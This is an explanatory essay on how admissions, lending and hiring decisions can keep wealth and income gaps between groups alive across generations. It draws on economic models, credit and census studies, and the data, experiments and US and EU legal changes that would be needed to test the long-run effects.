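Acharya, Arunachaleswaran and colleagues (2022), in *Wealth Dynamics Over Generations*, model a university that chooses between applicants from groups with equal talent but unequal family wealth. The university could equally be an employer. It sees only a score, such as a test result, that reflects both talent and wealth, because richer families can pay for tutoring. The share of a group that gets in becomes the average wealth of the group's next generation, on a scale from 0 to 1:

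m(t+1) = 1 − Φ(K × (τ − (1 − α) × m(t))),

K = √(β²γ² + (1 − β)²σ²) / (αβγ² + (1 − α)(1 − β)σ²).

The symbols have these meanings:

- m(t) is the group's average wealth in generation t;
- α is the weight the university gives to talent, which leaves 1 − α for wealth (it may want full fees or future donations);
- β is the weight of talent in the score, which leaves 1 − β for wealth;
- τ (tau) is the bar, so the university admits anyone whose expected mix of talent and wealth is at least τ;
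- γ and σ are the spreads (standard deviations) of talent and wealth within a group;
- Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x;
- K combines the weights and spreads, and a higher K makes admissions more sensitive to a group's average wealth.

Suppose α and β are both 0.5 and the bar is 0.25. The score then measures exactly what the university wants, and the university admits everyone who scores 0.25 or more. Talent averages zero in both groups, so a group with average wealth of 0.45 has an average score of 0.225. If talent and wealth each have a standard deviation of 0.2, scores have a standard deviation of 0.14, so the group's average applicant falls 0.18 standard deviations below the bar and 43% of the group gets in. In a group with average wealth of 0.55, 57% get in. The table repeats the calculation for later generations.

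| Generation | Spreads of 0.2: poorer group | Spreads of 0.2: richer group | Spreads of 0.4: poorer group | Spreads of 0.4: richer group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.45 | 0.55 | 0.45 | 0.55 |
| 1 | 0.43 | 0.57 | 0.46 | 0.54 |
| 3 | 0.36 | 0.64 | 0.48 | 0.52 |
| 5 | 0.26 | 0.74 | 0.49 | 0.51 |
| 10 | 0.07 | 0.93 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Long run | 0.06 | 0.94 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

With the smaller spreads, people in each group are much alike and many score close to the bar, so a small change in the group's average wealth moves many of them across it. The gap at first grows by about 40% per generation (a persistence of 1.4). It stops growing near the extremes, where more wealth changes few admissions, so 0.06 and 0.94 are both attracting fixed points. The third fixed point is 0.5, but a group that starts slightly above or below it moves away. With the larger spreads, persistence starts at about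 0.7 and both groups end up at 0.5.

Acharya and colleagues prove that there is only one fixed point when K × (1 − α) is at most √(2π), or about 2.5. This product is 3.5 with the smaller spreads and 1.8 with the larger ones. The researchers also tried a grid of settings in which several fixed points seemed possible, and about 30% had three. That figure is not an estimate of how common lasting gaps are in reality, because nobody has measured these settings.

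### Selecting on talent alone

If the university cares only about talent, α is 1 and the term (1 − α) × m(t) disappears from the formula. A group's past wealth then has no effect on its admissions, and the two groups are equal after one generation.

This works because the university corrects the scores. It knows that wealth has raised the average score to 0.275 in one group and 0.225 in the other, so it requires a score 0.05 higher from the richer group. It can't do this if it doesn't know group membership or isn't allowed to use it. If it wants only talent but applies a single cut-off of 0.25 to everybody, it admits exactly the same people as in the table, and with the smaller spreads the gap becomes permanent.

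A purer test of talent can leave groups further apart if the university still values wealth. With spreads of 0.3 and the other settings as before, the groups meet at 0.5 under the half-and-half score but end up at 0.08 and 0.92 under a test that measures talent alone. The talent test gives the university no information about an applicant's own wealth, so the university assumes the average for the applicant's group, much as a lender does with a thin file. Acharya and colleagues prove that gaps shrink as the score comes closer to what the university wants, even if that means measuring talent less well. They would prefer that the university stop valuing wealth, for instance by ending preferences for the children of former students.

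The model leaves out a lot. It assumes that the university has unlimited places, so admitting more of one group never means admitting fewer of the other. It also assumes that only admission affects the next generation's wealth and that growing up poor does not affect talent. Even with fair admissions, an old gap may take a long time to close. In the model of *Fixed Points and Stochastic Meritocracies*, the gap lasts longer when a college place matters more for staying well off.

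### One large transfer or many small ones

A government could also give money to the poorer group. In the example with spreads of 0.2, the group has settled at 0.06 and needs to get past 0.5, after which it will rise to 0.94 without more help.

| Transfer per generation | Result | Total cost |
|---|---|---|
| Just over 0.44, once | Passes 0.5 at once | 0.44 |
| 0.10 | Passes 0.5 after eight generations | 0.80 |
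| 0.05 | Stuck at about 0.13 | No limit |

The smallest transfer fails because the group tends to fall back towards 0.06. At the worst point on the way up, the group loses 0.062 in a generation, so a regular transfer must exceed 0.062 to work. The middle transfer works, but much of the money only offsets this decline.

Acharya and colleagues prove that a single large transfer is best if the funder cares enough about future generations relative to the cost. Small transfers can be better for a funder who heavily discounts the future, because most of the cost comes later. This advice also depends on whether there is a tipping point. In the example with spreads of 0.4, the groups would become equal without any transfer.

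### A selector that plans ahead

The university in this model considers only current applicants. In *Allocating Opportunities in a Dynamic Model of Intergenerational Mobility*, Heidari and Kleinberg (2021) asked what a society would do if it cared only about how many people succeed, including people in future generations.

Suppose one place is left, and an advantaged candidate has a 60% chance of succeeding while a disadvantaged one has 58%. Counting only this generation, choosing the advantaged candidate yields 0.02 more expected successes. But if the disadvantaged candidate succeeds, the family joins the advantaged group, which raises the child's chance of success by, say, 40 percentage points. If the child also gets a place, that adds 0.58 × 0.4 = 0.23 expected successes. Even if later successes count half as much, this gain outweighs the 0.02. The society should therefore set a lower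 bar for disadvantaged candidates, even though it does not value equality for its own sake.

Heidari and Kleinberg show that it should do so only while the disadvantaged share of the population is above a tipping point:

tipping point = 1 − (c × a / 2h) × (1 + √(1 + 2h × d / (1 − d))).

Here c is the share of the population that can have a place, a is how much ability adds to the chance of success, h is the advantaged group's head start, and d is the weight on each generation relative to the one before. The tipping point always lies between 0 and 1 − c. With c at 0.2, a at 0.6 and h at 0.4, it is 65% if d is 0.5, 42% if d is 0.9, and zero if d is 0.99. Below the tipping point, every place goes to the advantaged group, which is by then large enough to fill them all with stronger candidates.

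A weight of 0.5 per generation corresponds to discounting the future by 2.7% a year, an ordinary rate, and a weight of 0.9 to only 0.4%. So in this example, only a very patient society would have reason, on efficiency grounds alone, to keep favouring the disadvantaged until the group is small. An individual employer has even less reason, because most of the benefit from a worker's children goes to other employers. The model also assumes that the selector sees ability perfectly, and it deals with social class but not racial discrimination.

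### Parents' credit and children's pay

*Intergenerational Mobility and Credit* (Braxton, Chikhale and colleagues, 2024, revised December 2025) provides direct evidence on how parents' access to credit relates to their children's later earnings. It links US census records, credit reports and earnings data for 428,000 children whose parents' credit could be observed in 2005. It measures credit as the unused part of parents' limits on credit cards and similar accounts, and it measures the children's earnings in 2021 and 2022, when most were around 30.

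Parents with more credit also differ from other parents in other ways, so the study uses two natural experiments. The first compares parents who opened their first credit account two years apart. Scoring formulas give higher scores for older accounts, so the earlier group had credit limits about 9% higher, although the two groups earned almost the same. The second uses the removal of old bankruptcies and foreclosures from parents' credit reports, as the deletion studies did. Both experiments suggest a similar effect, with children earning 0.5 to 0.6% more when their parents had 10% more unused credit.

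The 2024 version had estimated the effect at 0.28 to 0.37%. By those estimates, a child whose parents had 30% less credit would earn about 1% less. The revised estimates imply about 2% less, or roughly $800 a year at the children's average earnings. Children from the worse-graded side of a redlining boundary had 2.9% lower wages, which is a similar order of magnitude. But a biased score may reduce credit by much less than 30%. A 5% reduction in parents' credit would lower the child's earnings by about 0.3%.

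The deletion estimate has a wide margin of error, from about 0.2 to 1.1% for 10% more credit. Bad marks removed after a child had turned 18 made no difference to the child's earnings, which supports the estimate. The first experiment is more precise but depends on the assumption that parents with older accounts are not better off or better organised in ways the data don't capture. Braxton and colleagues allowed for parents' age, education, earnings and home equity.

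The deletion studies found little or no gain in American adults' own earnings, and parents' earnings did not jump in this study either. The children seem to have benefited through what their parents could spend. In a separate sample of about 3,000 families with young children, 10% more credit was associated with 1.8% more spending on childcare. Credit also seems to protect children when a parent's income drops. A 20% fall in parents' earnings was associated with earnings about 3.5% lower for the child in later life, but only 2.1% lower if the parents had an average amount of unused credit.

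Children's credit records also tend to resemble their parents'. *Intergenerational Linkages in Household Credit* reports that when parents' credit scores were one standard deviation higher, their children's later scores were 35 points higher, even after allowing for parents' income. This is a correlation, and it was stronger in cities with low income mobility, so the same local conditions may affect both, as the evidence linking where children grow up to how they repay suggests.

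### How easier credit can reduce mobility

Braxton and colleagues conclude that easier credit made family background matter more in the United States between the 1970s and the 2000s. This is unexpected if more credit helps children, and helps those from poorer families most. The researchers built a simulation of families and fitted it to their estimates. To match the changes over the period, they raised credit limits from about 5% of earnings to 25% and, at the same time, made bankruptcy less damaging to the people who went through it.

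Higher borrowing limits let parents spend slightly more on their children's development. But cheaper bankruptcy gave families less reason to save for emergencies, so they had less savings and came closer to their borrowing limits. As a result, parents, particularly poorer ones, spent less on their children.

The second effect, on mobility, was larger. The study measures mobility by the percentage increase in children's earnings associated with a 1% increase in their parents' earnings. This figure rose from 0.238 to 0.258, which means mobility fell. If one family earns twice as much as another, its children would earn 18% more than the other's at the old figure and 20% more at the new one.

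The natural experiments can't show this effect because they compare families with similar wealth, some of which happen to have more credit. The simulated families have decades to change how much they save. A loan can therefore help an unfairly rejected parent even if making credit and bankruptcy easier for everyone reduces mobility.

The simulated fall in mobility is less certain than the effect of parents' credit. To reproduce the low number of bankruptcies in the 1970s, Braxton and colleagues had to make the penalty for bankruptcy almost six times as severe as in the 2000s. If the penalty had been only 10 or 20% more severe, the tighter credit limits would have mattered more, and simulated mobility would have risen instead.

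### The wealth gap since 1870

Wealth can preserve a gap for far longer than a credit limit can. *Wealth of Two Nations* (Derenoncourt, Kim and colleagues, 2024) reconstructs the average wealth of Black and white Americans from 1860 to 2020. In 1870, five years after the end of slavery, white Americans had 23 times as much wealth per person as Black Americans. The ratio fell to 10 by 1920 and 7 by the 1950s, but was still 6 in 2020.

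The researchers then simulated what would have happened if both groups had saved the same share of their income and earned the same capital gains since 1870. Each year,

next year's wealth = (1 + capital gains rate) × (wealth + saving rate × income),

with capital gains of 1% and saving of 5% for everyone. Incomes grew as they really did, by 2.3% a year for Black Americans and 2% for white Americans.

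The simulated ratio of white to Black wealth falls quickly at first. In 1870 Black Americans' wealth was worth about one year of their income, so saving 5% of income increased their wealth by 5%. White Americans' wealth was worth 6.6 years of their income, so the same saving rate increased it by less than 1%. As Black wealth grows relative to income, saving adds proportionally less to it and the ratio falls more slowly. It is still 3 in 2020 and 1.4 in 2200. On a logarithmic scale, an average of about 85% of the gap persists from one generation to the next between those dates, or 99.3% from one year to the next.

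This is strong evidence that a wealth gap can last for centuries after people get equal chances to save and invest. But the simulation uses actual incomes, which discrimination in schools and jobs held down, so it doesn't show what would have happened without bias. Another run used the 2020 income gap from the start and produced a wealth ratio of 1.8 in 2020 instead of 3. So a good part of the remaining gap in the main simulation comes from how slowly incomes converged, not from the wealth people had in 1870.

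The wealth gap between Black and white Americans has been growing again since the 1980s. Derenoncourt and colleagues attribute this mainly to differences in what the two groups own. Black households hold almost two-thirds of their wealth in housing and own few shares. Share prices have risen five times as much as house prices since 1950. The gap can therefore widen even if no lender or employer treats anyone unfairly from now on.

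### Income gaps close faster, unless something reopens them

Chetty, Hendren and colleagues (2019), in *Race and Economic Opportunity in the United States*, compared Americans' incomes with those of their parents, ranking each generation from 0 to 100. White parents ranked about 25 points higher than Black parents on average. Each extra point in the parents' rank was associated with about 0.35 extra points in the child's rank.

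If Black and white children with equally well-off parents did equally well, the gap would shrink to 35% of its previous size each generation, from 25 points to 9 and then to 3, so most of it would be gone within a lifetime. A persistence of 0.35 per generation is equivalent to about 0.96 per year.

In reality it has barely closed. *Racial Disparities in Economic Opportunity*, a set of course notes on this research, puts the gap among the children at 21 points. If mobility stays as it is, the notes calculate, the gap will settle at about 19, with white Americans at an average rank of 54 and Black Americans at 35. In the accumulation formula, a fixed point of 19.2 with persistence of 0.35 requires

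b = 19.2 × (1 − 0.35) = 12.5 points,

added afresh in every generation. This treats persistence as equal for both groups, but it fits the data well. A gap of 25 points among parents would leave 9, and adding 12.5 gives 21, which is the gap the notes report.

The income gap therefore lasts mainly because Black children end up with lower incomes than white children whose parents earned the same. A single past injustice could not sustain the gap at this level of persistence. Chetty, Dobbie and colleagues (2024) report in *Changing Opportunity* that racial gaps in mobility are shrinking while gaps between social classes are growing, so the 19-point forecast may be too high.

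Biased decisions could account for some of the 12.5 points, but so could anything else that affects Black and white children differently. Chetty and colleagues found that parents' education, wealth and marital status explain very little of the gap. Neighbourhoods don't explain it either, since Black boys grew up to earn less than white boys with equally well-off parents in 99% of small census areas. However, Black boys who moved early in childhood to areas with less poverty, less racial bias among white residents and more fathers present went on to earn more and were less likely to go to prison.

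Among children of equally well-off parents, the Black-white income gap comes entirely from differences in men's wages and employment. Black and white women show no such differences. Credit scoring is therefore unlikely to be the main cause, since men and women have almost identical scores. Most people arrested and jailed are men, so bias in policing and the courts fits the pattern better. Hiring bias mainly against Black men would too. Income data alone can't distinguish these explanations from each other or from causes that involve no biased decision.

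## Data that would test the long-run claim

Most research on long-term fairness proposes a model of how people respond to decisions, as the survey by Gohar and colleagues shows. A direct test would instead follow real people from an algorithm's score to their pay at least ten years later. It needs four things:

- the score that the lender, employer or judge saw at the time;
- the decision, including rejections;
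- a source of chance variation, so that some people got a better decision than others for reasons unrelated to their prospects;
- each person's income for ten years or more.

To measure inequality, researchers must also know each person's race, sex or family background.

A shorter study would struggle to measure persistence. Suppose a rejection costs someone $1,000 in the first year. Two years later, the yearly loss would be $810 if persistence is 0.9 and $960 if it is 0.98, a difference few data sets would be precise enough to show. After ten years, the gap would be wider, with yearly losses of $349 and $817.

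### What the existing data lack

| Data | Score | Decision | Income over time | Years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linked US credit, Census and tax records | Yes, but not the one lenders used | No | Yes | Credit 2004–2020, complete tax returns 1998–2021 |
| Criminal Justice Administrative Records System | No | Convictions and sentences | Through links to other records | Vary by state |
| US employer-employee records | No | Hires only | Yes | 1985–2025, most states from 2000 |
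| Home Mortgage Disclosure Act files | Confidential version only | Yes | No | Applications from 1990, scores from 2018 |
| Nordic population registers | No | Court decisions only | Yes | From 1967 in Norway, 1980 in Denmark, 1990 in Sweden |

The linked records of Bakker and colleagues show when a lender checked a person's credit, but not whether the lender approved or rejected them. A check with no new account afterwards could mean a rejection, but the person may have turned the loan down. The credit scores in the records are VantageScore 4.0, which only came out in 2017, so earlier lenders must have used something else. Anyone can download county averages from this research, but averages can't show what happened to a rejected applicant.

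NBER's *The Impact of Consumer Credit Access on Earnings Mobility* describes a related project that came closer to a full test. Researchers linked families' credit reports to earnings records and used three sources of chance variation in parents' credit. The estimates of children's pay in the previous section rely on two of them, the age of parents' accounts and the deletion of old bankruptcies. The third was the year parents bought their home, which left some families with more home equity to borrow against than others. Children whose parents could borrow more were also more likely to finish college and spent less time unemployed. The project spans more than ten years, but it measures how much parents could borrow, not a lender's score or decision.

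The Criminal Justice Administrative Records System (CJARS) follows people through arrest, court charges, probation, prison and parole. In a 2023 report, CJARS counted 44 million people in 34 states. The guide for researchers in J-PAL's *Criminal Justice Administrative Records System (CJARS) Data* lists only 24 states, so outside researchers may not be able to use data from all 34. They would also have to get risk scores from the courts.

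The employer-employee records, known as LEHD, cover over 95% of US employment every quarter, according to the Census Bureau's *LEHD Data*. Only some states let outside researchers use their data. The earnings data come from unemployment-insurance records, which leave out most self-employment. The files show who got a job but not who applied and was turned down. The latest release runs to the first quarter of 2025, according to the Census Bureau's *Release History and Errata*.

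Researchers use CJARS and LEHD through secure federal data centres. Under FSRDC's *The Researcher Handbook* (2026), they must have lived in the United States for at least three of the past five years, and the Census Bureau must judge that their project will help its own work. According to J-PAL, review for CJARS takes three to twelve months, and security clearance can add up to six more.

Researchers can add a company's own data to a project if the company signs an agreement. This is probably the quickest route to a direct test. If a lender still had its scores and decisions from 2012, researchers could link them to twelve years of existing earnings records.

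Access to other federal data has narrowed. The New York City Independent Budget Office's *Changes in Federal Data Access* (2025) reports that, as of December 2025, the research programme of the tax authority's Statistics of Income Division was taking no new proposals, and researchers could not get data from the federal agency that enforces job discrimination law. In June 2026 the Commerce Department banned the Census Bureau from protecting privacy by adding random errors to its statistics. The Census Bureau's *Understanding the New Disclosure Avoidance Policy* (2026) warns that the methods still permitted can reduce detail on small areas and groups. Outside researchers at the secure centres may still use other methods.

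The Home Mortgage Disclosure Act requires most larger US mortgage lenders to report each application, with the decision and the applicant's race, sex and income. Anyone can download the public files, but regulators keep the credit scores confidential. The files contain no names or Social Security numbers and give income only at the time of application. To follow applicants over time, a researcher would have to match applications to people using details such as the lender, the amount and the neighbourhood. Matching is hardest for rejected applicants, because they have no mortgage to match.

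Denmark, Finland, Norway and Sweden give each resident an identity number that links tax, school, family and court records. Approved researchers can use these records, usually through an institution in the country concerned. The records cover decades of income for almost everyone, but they show country of birth, not race, and don't include private companies' scores. The Swedish study of deleted defaults combined credit records with data on work and wages, so adding company data is possible.

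### Four sources of chance variation

A fixed cut-off is one source. Suppose a lender usually rejects applicants who score below 620, though its staff can make exceptions. Applicants with 619 and 620 are nearly alike, so a jump in later pay between them is probably due to the cut-off. If 70% of those just above it get a loan and 40% of those just below do, and the first group earns $150 a year more a decade later, then

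effect of a loan = $150 / (0.70 − 0.40) = $500 a year.

This comparison measures how a decision affects a person's prospects, the third link in the chain, but only for people near the cut-off. Researchers would need to check separately whether the score was biased. The comparison also misses effects on the rest of the market, such as another shop losing customers to one the borrower opened. It fails altogether if staff move favoured applicants above the cut-off.

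Researchers can also use the staggered adoption of a scoring system. A bank might introduce one in Ohio in 2012 and in Indiana in 2016. If the income gap between Black and white applicants grew from 20% to 21% in Ohio by 2016, and from 22% to 22.5% in Indiana, the estimated effect is

(21 − 20) − (22.5 − 22) = 0.5 percentage points.

This comparison of Ohio and Indiana covers every step from score to income but can't show which step was responsible. If researchers include everyone living in the area, it also captures local market effects, such as jobs that go to somebody else. Anything else that changed only in Ohio would distort the result. The clean comparison ends after four years, when Indiana adopts the system. Measuring a ten-year effect would require places that had not adopted the system for ten years.

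A lender could create its own chance variation by approving a random 500 of 10,000 applicants it would normally reject. If 400 of the 500 repaid, about 80% of the whole rejected pool would have repaid, which supplies the repayment data missing because of selective labels. Splitting the results by race would show whether the score underrated one group. Comparing the incomes of the 500 and the other 9,500 ten years later would show how a loan affects later income. The experiment covers both the first and third links. A lottery represents the whole pool, whereas an exploration bonus favours people the lender knows least about.

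The lottery would still miss people who never applied. It also wouldn't show what happens if lenders approve all 10,000, who might then bid against each other for the same houses. And 100 of the 500 borrowers would default, some of them ending up worse off than if the lender had turned them down.

The fourth design assigns applications at random to a human or an algorithm, much as courts assign defendants to strict or lenient judges. An employer could send half its applications to recruiters and half to an algorithm, then years later compare the income gaps between groups in the two halves. This would measure how the choice of decision-maker affects income gaps among everyone who applied, not only marginal applicants. But like the Los Angeles policing trial, it would show no difference if both systems were equally biased, and it would miss feedback loops if both learned from the same records.

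To measure a feedback loop, researchers would have to assign whole towns to one system or the other and train each system only on data from its own decisions. Assigning whole towns would also capture effects on the local job market.

### How many people a test needs

If an algorithm hires 10 fewer of every 100 applicants from a group than recruiters would, and being hired raises their later pay by 10%, the applicants' average later pay is about 1% lower than it would be with recruiters.

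To see how many people it takes to detect that, assume average earnings of $40,000 a year and a standard deviation of $30,000. A 1% difference is $400. For an 80% chance of detecting it, with a 5% risk of a false alarm when there is no difference, the number of people needed in each of two groups is

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × (30,000 / 400)² = 88,200.

The 1.96 comes from the accepted risk of a false alarm, and the 0.84 comes from the desired chance of detecting a real difference. Halving the difference to be detected quadruples the required sample size. The table shows how the required sample size changes with the study design.

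| Design | People needed in each group |
|---|---|
| Simple comparison | 88,200 |
| Earnings before the decision predict half the variation | 44,100 |
| Only 30% of people get a different decision, which changes their pay by 1% | 980,000 |
| Testing whether the effect on Black and white people differs by $400 | 176,400 in each of four groups |
| Assigning whole towns with 1,000 applicants each | about 970,000 |

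The last row assumes that 1% of the variation in pay is between towns. People in the same town share a local economy, so each extra person there adds less information, and the number needed rises by a factor of 1 + 999 × 0.01, or about 11.

The company in the résumé-screening study had 88,666 applicants, about half the number needed for the simplest comparison. National records cover enough people, but one firm's experiment usually would not.

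Kentucky's old bail scores could be used to test the claim, but only to detect an effect much larger than the one in the earlier illustration, where one extra point at the cut-off cost about $87 a year per defendant. The scores seem suitable because they have a cut-off and the defendants scored in 2011 now have over a decade of later earnings. But even if earnings had a standard deviation of only $15,000, researchers would need around 470,000 defendants on each side of the cut-off to detect an $87 difference, which is more than one state could supply.

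### Laws on keeping and sharing records

A test also depends on firms keeping their scores. The EU's AI Act will require companies to keep the automatic logs of high-risk systems, generally for at least six months. High-risk uses include analysing CVs and assessing loan applications (Euronews, 2025). The duties were due to start in August 2026, but an amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed them (National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). AKOS, the Slovenian regulator, gives the new date as 2 December 2027 in *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*.

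The first ten-year results from logs required by the Act therefore can't arrive before the end of 2037. Someone would also have to keep the logs well beyond six months and match them to people's incomes. The amendment also gives companies a wider legal basis for processing personal data to detect bias, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). That could help them check a score for bias, but tracking applicants' pay for a decade is a different purpose and would probably need its own legal basis.

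The EU's Digital Services Act could provide data on advertising. Since October 2025, approved researchers have been able to request non-public data through a national regulator from very large platforms, including Facebook and LinkedIn, to study risks such as discrimination. They could ask which eligible users did and didn't see a job ad, information that outside researchers have lacked. But the law doesn't give them those users' tax records, and it doesn't cover lenders or employers.

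The main recent changes in the United States concern disparate impact. In April 2025 President Trump told federal agencies to give disparate-impact cases low priority. A year later the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which regulates consumer lending, removed the disparate-impact test from its fair-lending rules and stated that the Equal Credit Opportunity Act does not recognise disparate-impact liability (CFPB, *12 CFR Part 1002*). The change took effect on 21 July 2026 (Cooley, *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B*). In August the Federal Trade Commission also stopped enforcing disparate-impact claims (Berry, 2026, *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact*).

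The new lending rule faces two lawsuits, one in Washington, D.C., and another that the National Urban League and a Massachusetts group filed on 29 October 2026 (Rouzer, 2026, *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*). When the CFPB issued the rule, lenders could still face disparate-impact claims under the Fair Housing Act and many state laws, according to Mondaq's *Regulation B Rulemaking Finalized*.

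These changes may affect what lenders measure, though they don't delete any data. A lender that faces less risk of being sued over unintended gaps has less reason to calculate approval rates by race. But it might be more willing to share its records with researchers, because the records would be less useful to someone suing it. Federal rules require lenders to keep most consumer applications for only 25 months, so a ten-year study depends on lenders choosing to keep them longer.

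The CFPB has also cut back a planned database of small-business loan applications. A May 2026 rule reduced the number of lenders that must report from about 2,500 to about 280 (Cooley, *CFPB Finalizes Narrower Version of Section 1071 Small Business Lending Rule*). Lenders will no longer have to report prices or their reasons for rejecting an applicant (Steptoe, *CFPB Substantially Scales Back Section 1071 Small Business Lending Rule*). Data collection starts on 1 January 2028 (Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor, *CFPB Issues Final Section 1071 Rule*, 2026). Researchers will be able to compare approval rates at the largest lenders, but they won't be able to tell whether a low score was the reason for a rejection.
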